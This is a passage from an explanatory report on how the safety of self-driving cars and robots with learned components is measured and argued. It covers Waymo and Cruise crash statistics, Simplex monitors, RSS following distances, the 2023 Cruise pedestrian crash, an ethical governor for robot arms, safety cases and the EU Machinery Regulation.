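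The calculation also compares figures that count deaths differently. The national average counts each death once against the miles driven by all vehicles, while Waymo's total includes every death in any crash involving one of its cars. The San Francisco crash involved at least seven vehicles, counting the Tesla. Data from Teoh and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. In the cities they studied, human-driven vehicles were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo drove.

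Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes. The 95 percent interval for two crashes runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the fleet's fatal crash rate could be anywhere from 96 percent below the human rate to 20 percent above it. With no further fatal crashes, the upper end would fall below the human rate at about 330 million miles, and each additional one would raise that distance by roughly 70 million miles. Philip Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. Waymo also accepts that it cannot yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

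Deaths may not have fallen as much as serious crashes. Inferring the death rate from the injury rate relies on the ratio between them, which may differ for driverless cars. If Waymo's three serious crashes include both of its fatal ones, as its definition implies, two-thirds of its serious crashes were fatal, compared with roughly a tenth for human drivers. With only three crashes, this difference may well be chance, and Waymo seems to have caused neither death.

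### Compared with whom, and on which roads

Waymo's benchmark for human driving includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it includes them because it wants to measure its effect on current traffic, and because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Its crash record therefore supports a claim that it is safer than the average driver. To claim that it matches a careful and competent driver, Waymo would also have to estimate how much bad drivers raise the average crash rate.

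According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo vehicles had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury insurance claims over 25.3 million miles than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90 percent fewer than recent models with modern driver assistance. Newer brakes and sensors alone therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage.

Professional drivers would be another sensible standard for a taxi. A New York report claimed that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire drivers, but its researchers later retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*. The claim rested on three Waymo crashes, including the San Francisco crash at the red light. Even with sound data, three crashes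 would have been consistent with any ratio from about 0.3 to 4.4. The report's current version, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, describes Waymo's record as encouraging but still calls for a comparison with professional drivers, which would require reliable figures for their crashes and mileage.

Koopman expects robotaxis to cause only a third as much harm to occupants as ordinary taxis, because many drive empty. An ordinary taxi carries one person half the time and two the other half, an average of 1.5, while a robotaxi carries nobody half the time and one person the other half, an average of 0.5. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang estimates that occupancy accounts for about 42 percent of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure somebody. That estimate covers only injuries once a crash has happened,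 and Waymo's cars also crash less. Crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 percent, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Liu objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways and matches the geography of its trips, which partly answers the objection. But Waymo cannot match the time of day with the available human mileage data, and two streets in the same neighbourhood can have different speeds. The results also do not apply to freeways or snow, because the comparison includes neither.

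### Software that changes while the miles accumulate

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software. Liu doubts that pooling versions 1.0 to 3.0 makes sense, and Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Updates can introduce new hazards. In its recall filing, Waymo traced the first school-bus incidents to a software update. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool versions, that splitting the data reduces statistical power, and that it tests every release before deployment.

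If each new software version had to be evaluated without counting earlier versions' miles, the time required would depend on the kind of harm. At four million miles a week, Waymo would need about three and a half weeks without a serious crash to show with 95 percent confidence that a new version had a lower serious-crash rate than human drivers. For fatal crashes, it would need about eight months without one. Waymo could therefore publish serious-crash results for each major version, but a version may well be obsolete before anyone can assess its fatality rate.

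Waymo's successive reports provide some evidence about its recent software. In March, Waymo (2026) reported 92 percent fewer serious crashes over 170 million miles, followed by 94 percent fewer over 220 million in its June update (2026) and then 95 percent fewer over 271 million. All three percentages are consistent with a total of three serious crashes. If that is right, the fleet had none in the first half of 2026, when human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance. This makes it very unlikely that the newer versions had lost this advantage. It would not reveal a fault that rarely injures anyone, such as driving past stopped school buses.

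### Another operator

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a comparison. For Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, outsiders can only calculate how many miles its cars would have needed to drive to match the human crash rate. Teoh and colleagues attribute 32 police-reportable driverless crashes in San Francisco to Cruise. At the local human rate of 2.4 per million miles, that many crashes would correspond to about 13 million miles, roughly what Waymo drove in the city in all of 2024.

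The kinds of crash differed too. In 29 percent of Cruise's police-reportable driverless crashes, one vehicle hit the side of another at a right angle, compared with 17 percent of Waymo's. Backing accounted for 12 percent of Cruise's crashes and 2 percent of Waymo's. The researchers thought the driverless car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22 percent of Cruise's crashes and 16 percent of Waymo's. These percentages come from only 41 Cruise crashes and 64 Waymo crashes, and a company can have a larger share of one type just because it has fewer of the others.

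Jang's analysis compares only the mix of crashes, so it can cover all operators. In rear-end crashes with injuries, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Excluding Waymo gives a similar but much less certain estimate. The method cannot show whether an operator crashes too often, so a regulator would still need each operator's mileage.

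### Simulation, near misses and prior beliefs

Developers can gather other evidence before a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

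Simulation lets engineers repeat a rare danger thousands of times without hurting anyone. But they have to assume that the simulated sensors behave like real ones, that other road users react realistically, and that each situation occurs as often as in real traffic. If a simulator leaves out a cause of death that occurs once in 50 million miles, a billion simulated miles will not reveal it. Reconstructed human crashes show only whether the machine avoids human mistakes, but Liu says about 95 percent of the situations in which automated vehicles disengage or have accidents are routine for people.

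Near misses are far more common than deaths, so engineers can use them to estimate a death rate from fewer miles. Suppose a fleet has one near miss every 10,000 miles and one death for every 10,000 near misses, or one death per 100 million miles. After ten million miles, engineers would have 1,000 near misses to use in their estimate. But they also need to know the ratio of deaths to near misses, and a ratio taken from human drivers may not hold for a machine. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not brake or swerve, so a count based on hard braking would miss the incident even if the pedestrian jumped clear, and the car could have many deaths but few recorded near misses.

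Analysts can use Bayesian statistics to combine different kinds of evidence. They start with a prior, a belief about the accident rate before seeing the fleet's record, and the record outweighs it as data accumulate. Insurers do something similar when they blend a new customer's claims with those of comparable customers, a method called credibility weighting.

Suppose that two analysts each give their prior as much weight as 500 million miles of driving. Waymo's 271 million miles then count for 35 percent of the result and the prior for 65. The fleet's observed rate is 0.74 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. An optimist who was impressed by the simulations starts from 0.2, and a sceptic starts from the human rate of 2.2:

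optimist: 0.35 × 0.74 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.39

sceptic: 0.35 × 0.74 + 0.65 × 2.2 = 1.7.

The sceptic expects more than four times as many fatal crashes as the optimist, even though both use the same record. Both could choose weaker priors, but they would then again have to wait for more miles of driving. The optimist has to explain why tests and simulations deserve as much weight as 500 million miles on real streets, and she has to justify this again after a major software update.

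## Limiting the learned component and arguing that the whole is safe

Neither tests nor mileage can show in advance that a learned component will almost never fail to detect a person. Developers who want to use one anyway can surround it with simpler safeguards that engineers can check, so that its mistakes do less harm. They can also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

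### A monitor and a fallback

The usual arrangement of safeguards is called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A safe controller can do little more than bring the machine to a halt, but it is simple enough to verify. A monitor selects which controller runs the machine.

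Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. The monitor and the brakes together take 0.2 seconds to react, which adds 0.4 metres.

1. The learned controller proposes to continue at 2 metres per second.
2. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and checks whether the safe controller could still stop in time.
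3. If the obstacle is more than 1.4 metres away, the robot continues, and the monitor soon checks again.
4. If the obstacle is closer, the monitor disconnects the learned controller and the safe controller brakes.
5. The learned controller regains control only when there is clearly enough room, say 2 metres, so that the two controllers don't keep taking over from each other.

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. If it acted only when the obstacle was 1 metre away, the robot would hit the obstacle at about 1.3 metres per second.

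The fallback does not have to perform the robot's task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) separates capability from authority, so the learned controller may be far more capable than the fallback but may act only while the monitor's conditions hold.

Nesti and colleagues ran both controllers on one chip but isolated them from each other, so that a crash or cyberattack on the learned side would not spread. The monitor can also switch to the safe controller when the network's output arrives too late. They tested this on a small rover and on a pendulum that has to be kept upright, and the fallback prevented failures caused by the learned controller. For the pendulum, they could calculate which positions the safe controller would recover from. The rover's surroundings, though simpler than a street, were too complicated for that, so they set limits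 on its speed and its distance from obstacles instead.

### The safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of explicit driving rules that such a monitor can enforce. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Its best-known rule concerns the gap to the car in front. The rule assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone may reasonably expect, while the rear car at first speeds up and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is

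d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B,

where v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car, t is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the most the front car will brake. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose that both cars travel at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then

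6.95 + 0.25 + 22.2 − 12.1 = 17.3 metres.

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car has half a second to respond. It must then brake at 5 metres per second squared or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction. The car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again, so there can be no first collision.

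The proof holds only if the front car behaves as assumed. If it brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car needs 19.7 metres and may hit it. The rear car would have to treat the front car as stationary and keep 29.4 metres away to be safe against anything it does short of reversing. Cautious values protect against more kinds of behaviour but make the car hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. This is sensible because a manufacturer could otherwise prove its car safe by assuming that other drivers brake gently.

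*VLM-CASE* (2026) adds a margin for poor visibility, calculated by multiplying a distance that grows with speed by a factor that falls to zero when the view ahead is perfect. If the full margin at 50 km/h is 16 metres and the factor is one half, the car keeps another 8 metres, for a total of about 25. The paper uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text, to adapt the limits to the surroundings. The formula is still easy to check, but a learned component now supplies some of its inputs.

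### When a child runs out

RSS is meant to guarantee only that a car will never cause an accident. This limit matters most for pedestrians. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* considers a child who runs into the road at 10 km/h from behind a parked car. The camera may not detect the child until the car is only 0.3 metres from the child's path. To rule out a collision, the car would have to drive at less than 1 metre per second, even with 5 metres between it and the parked cars. Mobileye rejects this speed as too defensive.

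Instead, it defines when the car is responsible. The car is not responsible if it was not travelling unreasonably fast and if, once the child was visible, it did not accelerate, it braked, and its average speed until the collision was lower than the child's. To be certain of meeting the last condition, the car would still have to drive no faster than the child, about 10 km/h.

Explicit rules have the advantage that outsiders can check them. For example, Mobileye gives a safe distance of roughly 15 metres for a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, but its formula gives about 5 metres with the values it states (half a second's delay, and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared).

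### The monitor has to see the person

A car that fails to detect a pedestrian can follow every rule about distances and still hit her, because it has no distance to put into the formula. One remedy is to give the monitor its own, simpler way to detect objects. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a detector that uses lidar and no machine learning. The detector establishes only that something is there, not whether it is a person. It is guaranteed to detect any object at least kx + b tall, where x is the object's distance and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

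The speed limit that follows from the guarantee depends on whom it has to protect. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 metres, the guarantee covers a child 1.1 metres tall at up to 45 metres. A car with a half-second response and brakes that slow it by 7 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 79 km/h. For a person lying on the road, 0.3 metres high, the guarantee holds only within 5 metres, so the car could drive at no more than about 20 km/h.

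In an earlier version of the design, the monitor could only order a full stop. Bansal and colleagues let it first report to the learned planner which limit the plan broke and request another plan. The car stops only if the new plan fails too. They also let the monitor use lane markings detected by a network. Safety standards normally forbid this, because the network's errors could spread to the monitor, so they set out conditions under which they consider it acceptable. Their safety guarantee also assumes that the car starts in a situation from which some safe action exists, and that this action leads to another such situation. Stopping is nearly always such an action on an empty road, but after a collision it may be hard to tell which action is safe.

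### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing the road ahead against her signal. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together the following sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds before or after the taxi's impact | Event |
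|---|---|
| 7.9 before | The pedestrian enters the crossing |
| 5.3 before | She leaves the taxi's lane, and the taxi goes on accelerating |
| 4.7 before | Oncoming traffic forces her to stop in the Nissan's lane |
| 2.9 before | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| 0.8 before | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| 0.25 before | The taxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h |
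| 0.2 after | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 after | It stops |
| 1.83 after | It moves off again to pull over |
| 8.8 after | It stops for good, with her underneath |

The taxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Its software had tracked her and the Nissan, and their predicted paths crossed, but it did not account for a possible collision between them.

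The taxi moved a second time because its software classified the impact as a side collision, for which the programmed fallback was to pull over. If the software had recognised a frontal collision, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed put. Cruise says a mapping error contributed, because the software did not register that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. The taxi dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h, causing serious injuries. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

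Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition, which means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over is often the better fallback, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another collision or block an ambulance. Cruise had also been criticised for taxis that stalled and held up traffic. No single fallback suits every situation. Cutting the power makes an ordinary robot arm safer, for example, but can bring a humanoid down on somebody. A system with several fallbacks needs a way to choose between them, and in this case the system chose using a mistaken description of the scene.

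A wheel began to spin against the pedestrian's body, and the software detected that the car was not moving as it should and brought it to a gradual stop. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres. The crudest monitor, which had no information that a person was there, limited the harm after the car had failed to detect her.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car should stay where it is until it has located everyone, including anyone underneath it, and should wait for a remote assistant if necessary. The assistants in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving. According to Cruise's recall notice for 950 units of the software (NHTSA, 2023), further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury. The technical investigators found no hardware or software failure, so a search for broken parts would not have revealed the danger.

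### An ethical governor

A different kind of safeguard tries to judge whether a task is acceptable before the machine starts it. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, designed one for robot arms. A small language model reads a written description of the task and estimates the probability p that it is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score,

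R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V,

where U is 1 minus the larger of the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", and V is the variance of these two probabilities. If R reaches a set limit, the arm moves to a safe pose instead of carrying out the task. The paper does not give a value for the limit.

U is meant to make the governor more cautious when the model's prediction is uncertain, but V is largest when the prediction is certain, so the two terms partly offset each other. Under the usual sample variance formula, which fits the scores in the paper, together they always add between 0.075 and 0.1 to the score. The score is therefore little more than the model's own probability, rescaled. For a task to which the model assigns a 90 percent probability of being unsafe, the score is 0.54 + 0.02 + 0.064 = 0.624.

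The model learned from everyday descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, but moral disapproval is a poor guide to physical danger. Lying to a friend is wrong but physically harmless, while "move the box to the shelf" sounds harmless even if a child is standing in front of the shelf. The governor scores only the description of an action, so the same words get the same score whether the room is empty or full. The paper presents the governor as a supplement to physical safety controls, and it could be useful in that role, for instance by refusing an instruction to hit someone.

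In testing, the model recognised 866 unacceptable cases and missed 419, about a third. It correctly passed 1,173 acceptable cases and raised 324 false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 73 percent. During training, its errors on new examples grew while its errors on familiar ones shrank, a sign that it was partly memorising. A conservative filter would miss fewer dangers and raise more false alarms, although the paper calls these results consistent with a "conservative supervisory safety filter".

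The robot-arm trials were simulations based on task descriptions. They support the claim that the software can turn a sentence into a score and use it to stop a simulated arm, but they provide no evidence about how often a real arm would hurt someone. A Simplex monitor that measures distance also makes mistakes, but at least distance determines whether the arm can hit a person.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

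All these safeguards depend on assumptions, such as how hard other drivers brake or how tall a pedestrian is. A safety case sets out these assumptions so that other people can examine them. It begins with a claim, such as that a shuttle is acceptably safe on a particular route. This claim is broken into smaller ones, with an argument for why together they are enough to support it. Evidence such as test results supports the smallest claims. The new United Nations rules for automated driving require manufacturers to have a safety case.

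The British standards body BSI published a worked example that applies ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI in road vehicles, to a learned component. In the example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), the component is a network that detects stop signs in camera images. The table gives the main steps.

| Claim | Why it matters | Evidence |
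|---|---|---|
| The network finds stop signs in 95 percent of images taken within 80 metres of one | The car can then stop comfortably | Analysis of speed, braking and the number of images |
| It has a mean average precision of at least 0.90 | This score combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position | Tests on images kept out of training |
| The training images suit the task | The network learns from them | About 52,000 images from German roads, without signs that Britain does not use, and checks of the labels |
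| The network also works in rain, fog, glare and darkness | The car will meet these conditions | Tests on separate images, some of them artificially altered |

People who had not developed the network assembled the final test images and included difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign. The network reached the required score up to a haze level of 0.5, but the requirement covers everything up to heavy fog. A good safety case makes a gap like this visible, and Hawkins mentions that the developers may respond to such a result by restricting the vehicle to a certain level of fog.

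The first claim has a weakness that the example does not discuss. Suppose that a car passes 20 stop signs and takes 100 images of each. If the network misses each sign in five of the images, the car can still detect every sign from the other 95. If the network detects 19 of the signs every time but misses the other in all 100 images, the car drives past that sign without stopping. The success rate is 95 percent in both cases, so the developers would also need to limit the share of signs that the network never detects.

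Some of the evidence is also indirect. The developers had too few pictures of heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones, some made with generative AI. Good results on the synthetic pictures are evidence about real rain only if the artificial rain causes the same errors. Reviewers can raise such objections because the argument is written down. They would have much less to question if a developer reported only the score of 0.90.

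### Waymo's twelve criteria

A safety case for a whole vehicle has to combine hundreds of such arguments. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) describes the criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a new version of its system is ready.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Causes of hazards, from faulty parts to foreseeable misuse |
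| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could succeed, and with what result |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Its response to conflicts that others start, compared with a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving |
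| Rules of the road | Compliance in tests and in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Foreseeable situations that could cause serious injuries |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Known risks, and whether staff resolve them on time |
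| Field safety | New dangers that appear in service |

No criterion automatically overrides the others. This allows Waymo to weigh different kinds of evidence, but it could let a good collision forecast make up for poor compliance with traffic law. The criteria can also conflict. For example, a company that wants fewer strandings has a reason to make its cars pull over after a collision, as Cruise's taxi did.

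At Waymo, the experts responsible for each method propose targets, and a committee of senior staff reviews them. The Safety Board approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results, and later decides whether to approve the release. It can restrict a release to certain cities, limit the number of miles driven, or roll the release out gradually. Favarò and colleagues report that a single event has been enough to block a release or restrict a service.

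All these people work for Waymo, and the paper contains no numerical targets. It explains that industry and regulators must first settle what to measure and then agree on minimum benchmarks. That is a reason not to present Waymo's targets as a standard for everyone, but the company could still publish them as its own. Unless it does, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether they are strict. The August 2025 update that led cars to drive past stopped school buses presumably went through this kind of review, so either the tests missed the problem or the targets allowed it.

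*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) proposes that a self-driving system should fail no more often than human drivers, and that its provider should be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. The public could then see the limit, but the provider would still choose it. In practice, the outsiders who can refuse to let a system operate are public authorities, such as the California regulator that suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident.

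### A case written to persuade

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the machine. Its staff look for evidence that it is safe, and they may stop looking when the argument seems complete. Even honest engineers are prone to this confirmation bias, and a long, orderly document can make a weak argument look strong. Defenders of safety cases have three replies, none of which is sufficient alone.

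At Waymo, certified safety experts who did not develop the release methods write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This independent review helps against mistakes that come from familiarity with one's own work, but it helps less against pressure that affects the whole company. Hiring outsiders does not always solve the problem either. Cruise engaged the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its handling of the accident, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The firm's report strongly criticized Cruise's leadership but did not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Reviewers are more convincing if they choose their own questions, can publish their answers and do not depend on the company for their next contract.

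The second reply is to monitor the service in operation, because a safety case that predicts a number of accidents can turn out to be wrong. Suppose it predicts one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, or 20 in 30 million miles. The company could commit to suspending the service if there are 30 or more over that distance. The fleet would reach that limit about 2 percent of the time if the prediction is correct, and about 96 percent of the time if the true rate is twice as high. This method is far too slow for deaths, which are much rarer than injury crashes.

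The third reply is therefore that a company can also name single events after which it will stop. Waymo's field safety criterion provides for suspending all or part of the service, but the paper does not state what would trigger a suspension. The Cruise accident shows why it helps to decide this beforehand. Cruise's chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event" and kept the fleet running. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged a person, yet the company did not point this out to regulators in that day's meetings. If the safety case had required a halt whenever a car moved with a person underneath it, nobody would have had to decide whether to stop the fleet while worrying about press coverage.

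### Outside assessment under the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation 2023/1230, is due to make outside assessment compulsory for some machines from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive and covers robot arms and many other machines, but not ordinary road vehicles. Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but they must involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out such assessments, if a safety function relies on a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This applies to safety components sold separately and to systems built into a machine, although for built-in systems the body assesses only the learned system.

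A notified body can refuse a certificate, which gives it more power than a consultant whose advice the company may ignore. But manufacturers choose and pay the notified body. It also needs agreed methods for judging a neural network, and the main international specification for AI in safety functions is still a draft. The term "self-evolving" certainly covers a robot that goes on learning in the factory, but it is unclear whether it covers a network that learned from data and no longer changes after sale. Most pedestrian detectors are probably of this second kind.

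The rule gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions. If a network plans a robot arm's movements but a conventional scanner stops the arm whenever somebody comes too close, the scanner performs the safety function and the network may not need outside assessment. For an arm at a fixed bench, this design is often good engineering and also reduces paperwork. It is less practical for a robot that has to recognise people to determine when to stop.
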